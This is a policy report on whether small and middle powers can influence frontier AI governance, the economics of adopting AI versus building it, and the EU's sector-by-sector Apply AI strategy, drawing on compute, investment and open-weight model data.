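# Whether small and middle powers can shape frontier AI governance, and the EU's plan to gain from using AI

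## Which countries are middle powers in AI, and what counts as influence

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other countries buy or regulate these models, supply parts for them, or play no role. Their governments face two decisions. The economic one is whether to spend on building such models at home or on getting firms, hospitals and public offices to use existing ones. The other concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company practices that determine how developers train, test and release their models. Governance affects countries that build none of the leading models, whether or not they have a say in it.

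### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An older system, by contrast, might only read X-rays or filter spam. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art.

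Because the state of the art keeps advancing, lawmakers who want a fixed threshold have set it in compute, the computing power used to train and run a model. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model on which others can build) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would need about a month to reach California's threshold. The EU's law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

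A model's size is an imperfect measure of its ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A compute threshold is still useful because outsiders can estimate whether a developer is above or below it.

As of December 2026, the leading frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Chinese competitors close behind. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). The gap looks smaller in test scores. Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). That figure is older than Wang's estimate, and a few points on a benchmark can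 represent months of work.

Compute is distributed far more unevenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks where AI chips go, using customs records and data on domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Using Epoch's data, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China holds about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of US export controls.

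The pattern is similar for ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of all Chinese compute.

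The remaining countries have small shares of AI computing power. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's note that relays estimates from Epoch and the Federal Reserve, puts the EU's share below 5 percent. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing, but in May 2025 Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* described their role in AI clusters as marginal.

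Investment is concentrated in the same way. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites Stanford figures that put private AI investment in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but warns that the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. Brookings expects capital spending by the same five American companies to pass $700 billion in 2026. American start-ups raised $515.8 billion in venture capital in the first nine months of that year, and 82.7 percent of it went to AI, according to Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026). In single rounds in 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $65 billion. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, raised about $3.5 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026).

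Countries other than the United States and China look stronger when models are simply counted. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, credits the United States with 59 "notable" models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. The Next Web (2026), using Stanford's index, gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models. But "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and Brookings judges that the Korean models do not equal the best American and Chinese systems. When models are weighted by training compute, the United States and China account for almost the whole total, according to a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's database, with data to August 2026.

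### Middle powers and small states

Diplomats and scholars have long called states below the great powers "middle powers", without agreeing on which states those are. Some define them by military and material strength. Others look at a state's regional influence, how it behaves in international institutions, or whether its diplomats call it a middle power. Writers on AI at first used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

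Schwab and colleagues object that wealth is the wrong criterion. It leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions the researchers studied, and it undervalues Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several of the rich democracies in the G7. They define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. Such a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate the creation of models. But its market, regional standing or regulatory activity gives it some influence over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

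In this report, a middle power is a state, or the EU, that hosts no leading frontier developer but has influence through its market, expertise, supply chains or diplomacy. A small state, such as Singapore, has a small population and market, so its influence has to come from something other than size.

Defining the group by position does not settle the dispute, because the label still covers countries with little in common. Schwab and colleagues scored their jurisdictions on economic weight, defence, resources and computing infrastructure, diplomacy, democracy and AI institutions, and participation in international AI governance. Scores ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) divides the group into countries deeply embedded in the supply chain for frontier AI and countries mainly exposed to AI's effects. Taiwan, where one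 company makes almost every leading AI chip, and Peru are both among the twenty, but they are unlikely to choose the same strategy.

Defining a middle power as a country with some hold over AI companies partly assumes that middle powers can influence those companies, which is the question this report is trying to answer. "Weight" therefore has to mean only that a country has something a developer or a leading state wants or needs. Whether the country has ever used this to change how companies build or release frontier models is a separate question that has to be answered with evidence.

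### France, Canada and Britain

France and Canada both have companies that train general-purpose models from scratch, Mistral and Cohere. Schwab and colleagues still class both countries as middle powers, because outside estimates suggest that neither company had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. A single later training run above that threshold could change either country's classification.

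A French frontier model would change less than it seems to. Brookings points to Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft as a financier and customer. A frontier model built under such an arrangement would give the French government a developer to regulate, but American companies, and through them the American government, would still control much of what that developer needs.

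Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014, and Freedom Frequency counts it among the American labs without comment. Schwab and colleagues include the United Kingdom among their middle powers. However, their classification depends on whether a developer "headquartered there" has trained a frontier model, so DeepMind could disqualify Britain if the rule is read literally.

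Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities that belong to firms headquartered in a country from activities that take place on its soil under foreign ownership. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. They stress that neither tie establishes government control by itself.

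DeepMind gives Britain only partial control over a frontier AI developer. Parliament could impose duties on the London company and its staff, but the parent company in California holds the money and computing power, and the US government can give it orders. Britain is therefore best treated as a middle power with an unusually large community of people who have worked on frontier models, rather than as a third frontier state beside the United States and China.

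### Four channels of influence

A country without a frontier developer has four main ways to act on those who have one.

The first form of influence is setting conditions on market access. A government can require developers to meet certain terms before they sell to its firms and citizens. The threat of exclusion is stronger when the market is more valuable, which favours the EU. Brookings, otherwise critical of Europe's reliance on regulation, accepts that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies.

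Expertise in testing can give a country influence without the power to compel developers. A public institute that can find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in a model is useful to developers, who may act on its findings or ignore them. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have the power to act on their own findings.

A country can have influence by controlling part of the AI hardware supply chain. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), optics, wafers and fast memory that the American AI industry depends on, and their governments can restrict these exports. But they also need American processors, models and cloud services, so restricting exports risks retaliation.

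Diplomacy covers summits, treaties, shared technical standards and private persuasion. Middle powers have helped shape several diplomatic processes, including the AI summits and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Schwab and colleagues doubt that any middle power acting alone could write a treaty that binds frontier developers, and see more promise in building the practical arrangements that support international agreements.

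### What counts as influence

Observers disagree about how much influence this record shows. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that middle powers' domestic rules had at best a marginal effect on frontier development and are now counterproductive. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and he wants middle powers to concentrate on governing how people and firms deploy AI. Others count the laws, institutes and summits and conclude that middle powers matter a good deal. The two sides disagree partly because "influence" can refer to activity or to effect.

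In this report, a country has influence on frontier AI governance if a change in any of three things would not have happened without that country: the conduct of a frontier developer, the rules of a leading state (the United States or China), or a shared norm. A shared norm is an expectation that developers or leading states treat as a standard for their behaviour. A sentence in a communiqué is not a shared norm merely because many governments signed it.

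This excludes much of what governments present as influence. A seat at a summit is only a chance to persuade others. A domestic law counts only once it changes what a developer does or another government adopts the rule. A country with access to a powerful model, even early and privileged access, is a favoured customer, and it can lose that access at short notice. In June 2026, for example, an American government order led Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its newest models. Each of these may lead to influence later, and a country may have other good reasons to want them.

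In a hypothetical case, a country of ten million people hosts a conference on AI safety, passes a law requiring developers to assess chemical-weapons risks, and obtains a new American model for its hospitals a month before anyone else. So far it has no influence in this sense. Then its testing institute discovers that the model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent when asked in a particular way, and the developer postpones the worldwide release and retrains the model. The country has now changed a frontier developer's conduct for users everywhere, unless the developer's own staff had already found the flaw and planned the delay. News reports would be the same in either case.

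The second half of the test is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a developer had already planned. Timing helps a little, since a change that came before the rule or the finding cannot be its result. The developer's own explanation also helps a little, although a company may credit a regulator out of courtesy or blame one for a decision it wanted to make anyway. Other possible causes need checking too, since a developer that publishes a safety plan when both California and the EU require one may be obeying either, or protecting itself against lawsuits.

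Influence also depends on how many people a change reaches. A company that adds a form for customers in one country, or withholds a product there, has changed its conduct, but people elsewhere still get the same model on the same terms. A change to the model itself, or to the tests its developer runs before every release, affects everyone who uses the model.

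## The argument that using AI pays more than building it

Given the gap in money and computing power, a middle power may do better to become good at using frontier models than to build one. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, describe adapting frontier AI to government and the economy as a race that middle powers could even lead. The economic argument for this strategy has three premises:

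1. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, enrich the countries that spread them widely, wherever the inventors live.
2. Building frontier models costs a great deal, and competition takes away most of the profit.
3. Cheap models follow the frontier closely, so a country can have nearly the best AI without paying the highest price.

Such a country should therefore spend its money on adoption, meaning the use of AI by firms, public bodies and people, and leave building frontier models to others.

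The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list. Foreign suppliers must keep selling, and the country using the AI must keep enough of the gain (value capture). Anton Leicht, who co-wrote the paper on adaptation, has since become the sharpest critic of both.

### Diffusion theory

The historical premise owes most to Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studied why some countries gained on their rivals during past technological revolutions. His explanation, as summarised in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), is that long-run growth comes from the broad adoption of general-purpose technologies across many sectors. This spread through an economy over time is called diffusion. The usual explanation, leading-sector theory, is that a country pulls ahead by dominating a few new industries before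 anyone else does. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that the two industrial revolutions and the later contest between the United States and Japan in information technology all supported his explanation instead.

The theory is appealing partly because an industry that makes up 2 percent of an economy has to grow by half to add as much output as a 1 percent gain in every industry. But the broad gain takes longer, because thousands of firms have to train people and rearrange their work. Ding therefore strongly emphasizes what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and institutions that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

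Japan is Ding's most useful case for a country deciding whether to build AI or use it. In the 1980s it led the world in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, he argues that this never happened because American employers put computers to work more widely, which they could do because the United States had a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he similarly attributes Britain's early industrial lead to the slow mechanisation of the whole economy rather than to the fast-growing cotton industry.

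The Japanese case is open to dispute. Japan's property and stock bubble burst at the start of the 1990s and its working-age population began to shrink soon afterwards, so its slowdown has causes unrelated to computers. American companies also made the leading microprocessors and operating systems, so the United States was far more than a user. The case shows that dominance in hardware was not enough, but it does not show that a country can do without producers.

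The theory is also hard to apply to AI in middle powers. Ding compares great powers over decades, while a middle power has to import AI, which changes every few months. A nineteenth-century mill owner who bought a foreign machine could keep running it whatever the seller's government later decided, but a firm that uses an AI model over the internet is renting a service that the supplier can end in a day.

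### Why building may pay badly

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that model developers will keep little of the wealth they create. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, but a business has no similar tie to an AI model and can send the same text to another provider by changing its software's settings. Developers also compete with open-weight models, whose parameters are published for anyone to download and run. When they wrote the paper in spring 2026, the most popular Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

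The companies that supply AI developers are in a much stronger position. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, cannot make enough advanced chips to meet demand. AI processors were on course to take 60 percent of its most sought-after production line in 2026, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the profits to go to chip companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and to the firms and public bodies that reorganise their work around AI.

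They also doubt that a developer can ever stop spending. They cite Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has risen by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016, and argue that a company that pauses to collect its profits soon loses its lead. They compare this to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its revenue on staying ahead of imitators, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

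Anthropic's figures support only part of this argument. The company told investors that it expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the first quarter's, and an operating profit of about $559 million, a margin of about 5 percent. It reportedly expected to return to losses later in the year. Such thin profits fit the theory. But customers paid Anthropic about twenty times what a Chinese rival charged, which they would not have done if the models were interchangeable.

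The costs are even higher for a newcomer. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, and about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, to build a competitive frontier model. He expects the cost to rise by roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay, and he knows of no clear way for the investors to get their money back.

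### A worked comparison

The EU produces goods and services worth roughly $20 trillion a year. If adopting AI raised this by 1 percent, the gain would be $200 billion a year. The 1 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of gains so far. OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI developers, had revenue running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, so the EU's gain would be about four times as large.

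Revenue also overstates what a developer is worth to its home country, because much of that revenue pays for chips, some of which are made abroad. At Anthropic's 5 percent margin, $50 billion of sales would yield $2.5 billion in profit, and the home country would also benefit from the salaries and taxes the company pays there. European firms have to pay for the AI they use, so if they send $20 billion a year to foreign suppliers, $180 billion of the gain remains in Europe.

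A country can both build and adopt AI, as the United States does, so the comparison only helps a government decide whether its next euro would do more good in building or adoption. Its results also depend on how the supplier and employers behave.

**The supplier raises its price.** If the bill quadruples to $80 billion, Europe keeps $120 billion of the $200 billion gain, and adoption still looks worthwhile. Europe keeps less than OpenAI's total revenue only if the bill passes $150 billion. Whether a supplier could charge that much depends on the alternatives. Suppose an open-weight model would deliver $160 billion of the gain and cost $5 billion to run. Customers who switched would keep $155 billion, so the leading supplier could charge at most $45 billion before they left. Without an alternative, it could take nearly the whole $200 billion.

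**AI replaces workers whose wages were taxed at home.** Suppose the AI bill is still $20 billion, but AI also takes over work for which employers used to pay $200 billion in wages, and the workers find no new jobs that year. Employers save the wages and sell the extra output, so their profits rise by $380 billion after paying for the AI. If the government takes 40 percent of wages and 20 percent of profits, it loses $80 billion in tax on wages and gains $76 billion in tax on profits. Output has risen by 1 percent, but the treasury is $4 billion worse off before it pays any unemployment benefit. At the higher AI price of $80 billion, the shortfall grows to $16 billion. These tax rates are illustrative, but most rich countries do tax labour considerably more heavily than capital, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*.

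If the supplier withdraws access before firms have cut any jobs, Europe loses the $200 billion gain and returns to where it started. If the supplier does so afterwards, Europe also loses the $200 billion of work that AI had taken over, at least until firms can rehire, and output falls to 1 percent below its original level. A downloaded open-weight model would make up most of the loss if Europe had enough computers to run it.

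### The frontier premium and the Carnegie matrix

In the example, the supplier's power depends on how much better its model is than the cheap alternative. Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, calls the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap ones the "frontier premium". In his view, a middle power's strategy should depend on two variables, the size of this premium and the speed of progress at the frontier. Combining them gives four possible worlds, which he labels "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

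Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company, or a small group of them, has systems that nobody else can copy. More computing power keeps bringing large improvements, and developers have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The American government then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems from foreigners. Adoption alone fails in this scenario because other countries may be unable to get those systems. Winter-Levy advises them to hold something the United States cannot easily do without, such as a position in the supply chain for AI chips.

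The strategies for the other three worlds can be inferred from the variables and the labels. "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress with a small premium. Capable AI is then cheap everywhere, no supplier can charge much for it, and firms have time to reorganise, so adoption is clearly the best use of public money. "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small premium. Every competitor can get good models too, so adoption remains the best strategy, but a country that is slow to retrain workers and change its institutions quickly falls behind. "Tiered Access" seems to fit slow progress with a large premium, where the best systems stay expensive or restricted. A country in that position first needs good terms of access, and its gains from adoption depend on the tier it reaches.

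Winter-Levy warns that the two variables are connected, because heavy spending on computing power may both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world may also move from one quadrant to another. He therefore recommends supply-chain chokepoints as a hedge valuable in almost every future, along with gathering information and keeping options open. Adoption is the leading strategy in two of the four quadrants, both with a small frontier premium.

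### How closely cheap models followed in 2026

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. This gap was similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. The strongest open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so Kimi was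 only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

A gap of three or four months is short for a hospital that needs years to change how its staff work. But these are averages, and some gaps are larger. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to what a user would notice. One reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who co-wrote an earlier plan for a publicly funded European model, made the same complaint about the scores Chinese developers report.

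The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight system, GLM-5.3, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months that summer, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

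How customers use the cheaper models matters as much as the models' scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By contrast, they thought almost nobody had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work. Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled in March.

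The evidence supports the premise for general office and software work but weakens it for security. A country may therefore be in two of Carnegie's quadrants at once, because its tax office can treat AI as a cheap commodity while its cyber defenders face a large premium. Even the commodity is mostly foreign, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. Their developers cannot withdraw a model after publishing it, but they might never publish its successor.

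### Leicht's objection

Leicht agrees that middle powers are unlikely to build frontier models, but denies that this leaves them comfortably placed as customers. He argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that a country without its own frontier AI "may capture the risks while failing to reap the benefits".

A country faces risks from AI whether or not it adopts the technology. Criminals can use AI against its citizens, and foreign firms that use AI well can undercut its exporters and service companies. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Anyone with the model and the money could attempt the same in any country.

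The worked example only partly captures why the benefits are less certain to arrive. If AI displaces American workers, their government can tax the developers and redistribute the money. Leicht points out in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a middle power has no such fallback when revenue moves from its own workers to American companies. He and Ball also asked, in their summary for the Foundation for American Innovation, how governments could support citizens as income shifts from labour to capital and from their own economies to the countries that build AI.

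Access is also uncertain. Developers worry about misuse and distillation and may run short of computing power, all of which give them reason to serve trusted American customers first. When Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026, the group initially included no foreign firms or governments. Leicht calculates that by late May a few American companies had a two-month head start.

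A two-month lead matters little if rivals have time to catch up. Leicht expects it to matter more where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or cyber defence, because how good a model needs to be there depends on the opponent's model. He also thinks small leads could accumulate in research. A firm that discovers a better material first can test it first, feed the results back into its AI and begin the next round before its rival finishes the first. If everything else in the economy speeds up too, the rival never catches up. The rival's country might still grow richer in absolute terms, but it would have less and less that the leading states wanted.

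He doubts that cheap models will prevent this. Imitators have to pay rising training costs out of much smaller revenues, and he writes that Chinese firms seem to be giving up open publication. He thinks only a frontier model of their own would be certain to protect middle powers. He does not expect them to build one, so he recommends that they secure access by agreement, make their labour markets more flexible, and specialise in things that remain scarce when intelligence is cheap, such as precision manufacturing.

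Forethought, a research group, argues that access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant. An AI model creates value only when combined with factories, physical labour, expertise, supplier relationships and trusted brands, whose owners may keep most of the surplus. In that case, Germany's machine builders would gain from better AI much as they gained from better computers. Leicht himself concedes that a few months' lead in research matters little when a new product takes two years to reach the market.

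Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that a lack of intelligence rarely holds an organisation back. A tax authority that uses AI to detect fraud still has to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a slightly cleverer model does not change that. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records, yet more than a decade later its doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. On this view, countries that fail to reorganise will fall behind, whether or not they have the newest model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also want middle powers to fund a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier, as insurance against a supplier that rations access or locks in its customers.

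The fiscal objection is serious, but a government that cannot tax OpenAI's profits can still tax the domestic companies that profit from using OpenAI's models. Leicht favours paying for the transition with corporate income tax. This works only if those companies survive foreign competition and their profits stay in the country. In the worked example, raising the tax rate on profits from 20 percent to a little over 21 percent would have closed the gap at the original price.

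Leicht openly assumes that AI progress will continue or accelerate, that American developers will collect most of the gains, and that this will radically transform the economy. This places him in Chokepoint World, whereas Garicano and Saa-Requejo assume a small premium. The events of 2026 support Leicht on access, because the American government showed in June that it could cut off foreign users. They do not yet support him on imitation, because open publication has continued in both China and the United States. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

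### Whether large customers gain a say

A country could grow rich by using foreign models and still have no effect on how their developers train, test or release them. The argument that adoption brings influence as well as income rests on the country's position as a large customer. Developers incur much of the cost of a frontier model before the first sale, so they want to spread it over as many buyers as possible. Forethought makes this point when it urges middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists emerging economies and middle powers among the crucial consumers of AI.

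A government that controls a large share of those purchases could demand a discount, but also test results before a release or stronger safeguards against misuse. The developer would have a reason to agree as long as complying cost less than losing the sales. Brookings wants middle powers to coordinate their public purchasing, mainly to guarantee customers and revenue for their own suppliers. In principle, these governments could also use joint purchasing to bargain with American developers.

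A country can use its demand to influence AI developers only if its threat to buy elsewhere is credible. Easy switching, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect to hold down developers' profits, would also give customers more bargaining power. But most of a country's demand comes from thousands of separate firms that care about price and quality, and few would give up a better model to win a concession on safety testing. To use this bargaining power, a government would have to direct its own purchases or set rules for everyone else's.

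Dependence can also give the supplier's country influence over the customer. Chatham House, the London think tank, warns that states aligned with an AI superpower may have to accept its standards, regulations and values, and may have little freedom to change course if its priorities shift. A shortage of computing power would further weaken the customer's bargaining position, because a developer with more demand than it can serve loses little when one buyer leaves.

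## The EU's sector strategy, from Apply AI to the industrial AI blueprint

The EU is the largest middle power to have built a strategy around adopting AI. It wants to bring AI quickly into industries where Europe is already strong, such as machinery, cars and medicines. But the plan also included European models and data centres from the start, and by late 2026 it had expanded its aims for both and added chips.

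### From the Draghi report to the AI Continent Action Plan

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness. He attributed the EU's slow growth to weak productivity, and much of that weakness to the EU's failure to profit from digital technology. The second part of his report covers the economy industry by industry, from energy and cars to medicines and transport, with a separate chapter on computing and AI. The EU later organized its AI strategy by sector in a similar way.

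The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, set the goal of making the EU a global leader in AI. It dealt mostly with what AI developers and users would need, such as computing power, data, cloud services and skills. AI Factories, for example, are publicly supported computing centres where start-ups and researchers can train models, and AI Gigafactories are much larger versions. Computing centres alone do not bring AI into a car plant or a hospital, so the Commission published a second strategy six months later.

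### The Apply AI Strategy

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), dated 8 October, covers ten groups of industries:

- healthcare and pharmaceuticals
- robotics
- manufacturing, engineering and construction
- defence, security and space
- transport and cars
- telecommunications
- energy
- climate and environment
- farming and food
- culture and media

Apply AI treats the public sector as an eleventh area. At the time, 13.5 percent of EU businesses used AI. The EU had previously set a target of 75 percent by 2030 (Kroet, 2025, *European Commission eyes ramping up AI*).

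Each area has "flagships", measures that the Commission promises to launch or fund. Many AI tools for farming never reach the market because good data is scarce and suppliers' systems do not work together. The Commission therefore plans a shared platform where farmers can find and combine such tools. For transport, it wants a group of cities to run self-driving services with European providers. Local authorities will get an open-source model of the Earth's weather and environment to help them prepare for floods and droughts.

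The strategy also covers building models through its Frontier AI Initiative, which brings companies and universities together and includes EU-wide competitions to develop open frontier models. Participants get free time on European supercomputers, and the resulting models will be available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This support is small compared with the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a competitive frontier model would cost.

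To coordinate this work, the Commission turned an existing forum, the AI Alliance, into the "Apply AI Alliance", where companies, universities, trade unions and civil society groups can discuss the obstacles in their sector directly with policymakers. A new AI Observatory will monitor the effects and develop performance indicators, so the Commission published the strategy before it had settled how to measure its success.

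### From problem to measure in hospitals and factories

AI use in EU hospitals is limited and uneven. The European Commission attributes this to a shortage of good data, differences between computer systems, and staff who lack the skills to use AI or do not trust it. Its main remedy is a network of AI-powered screening centres, chiefly for cancer and heart disease.

These centres will also test AI tools in ordinary clinical work. A program that finds tumours reliably on one hospital's scans may miss them at another with different scanners or patients, so a hospital needs evidence that the tool works under its own conditions. The centres will produce this evidence using health records and images that EU countries share under common rules. A separate network of experts will write guidelines on how to check a tool before use and monitor it afterwards.

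This addresses the problems of data and trust fairly directly, but does less about hospitals' budgets and working routines. National governments run or regulate Europe's health systems, and a hospital convinced by the evidence would still have to buy the tool, connect it to its records and reorganise its radiologists' work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo identified this kind of reorganisation as the slow part of adoption.

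The Commission hopes that AI and automation can reverse the decline it sees in EU manufacturing, where production has been moving to cheaper regions. The sector has 2.2 million enterprises, employs 30 million people and generates about 14 percent of the EU's economic output. The Commission particularly emphasizes digital twins, which are computer models of machines, buildings or whole production lines. An engineer can use one to test a production line at a higher speed before speeding up the real one. Comparing a machine's sensor readings with its twin's predictions may also reveal a worn part before it breaks.

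Training an AI model for such work takes more data than most factories have. A single plant may record only a few failures of a particular part each year. A hundred plants together would record enough, but many compete with each other, and their data could reveal how they make their products. The Commission therefore wants trusted third parties to collect the data and protect each firm's secrets. It also plans to support AI models and agents for manufacturing, and to fund projects that take new tools from the laboratory to the factory floor.

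A firm with better data than its rivals still has little reason to share it, because the rivals gain more from pooling data than it does. A year later, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was still urging Europe to use its factory data when she arrived at a summit in Dublin, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

### Where the billion euros came from

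The Commission said it was "mobilising" about €1 billion for the strategy. This was not new money but funding reserved for AI within programmes already in the EU's long-term budget, including Horizon Europe for research, the Digital Europe Programme, EU4Health and Creative Europe. By April 2026 the Commission had earmarked the full amount for specific funding calls, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

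Split equally among the ten industries and the public sector, €1 billion would give each about €90 million. If manufacturing received the full €1 billion, each manufacturing enterprise would get roughly €450. Private investment does not make up for the limited public funding. Kroet cited Commission data that put venture capital investment in AI at close to €7 billion in the EU, compared with €12.9 billion in China and €58.5 billion in the United States.

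These sums make more sense as funding for things that no single company has a reason to pay for, such as clinical tests whose results every hospital can use, than as funding for adoption itself, for which they are far too small. Firms that expect to profit from AI will pay for their own software and training, so the strategy's success depends mostly on decisions that the Commission does not control.

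### "AI first"

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* web page encourages companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy". Under this policy, they would consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions, while carefully weighing the benefits and risks. For example, a town council redesigning its bus routes would ask early on whether AI could help, but could still decide against it.

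Virginia Dignum (2026), a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objects in *Apply AI* that a default in favour of AI is the wrong place to start. She argues that an organisation should first ask what it wants to achieve, for whom, and whether AI is a suitable means. She accepts that the strategy mentions risks, but the default puts the burden of proof on doubters, and she thinks it belongs with whoever wants to deploy the system.

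Her two examples are the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme. In the Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families as fraudsters, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Robodebt estimated benefit recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income, then demanded repayment of debts that many of them did not owe. Neither government was following an "AI first" policy, and Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic. The cases are therefore good evidence that careless automation can harm people, but only indirect evidence against the Commission's wording.

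Dignum's objection is more convincing for public bodies than for companies. A manufacturer that buys a useless maintenance system bears most of the cost itself, but a family can't switch to a different tax office when theirs wrongly accuses them of fraud. The Commission still plans to add guidance on "AI first" policies to the European Interoperability Framework, which advises public administrations across the EU.

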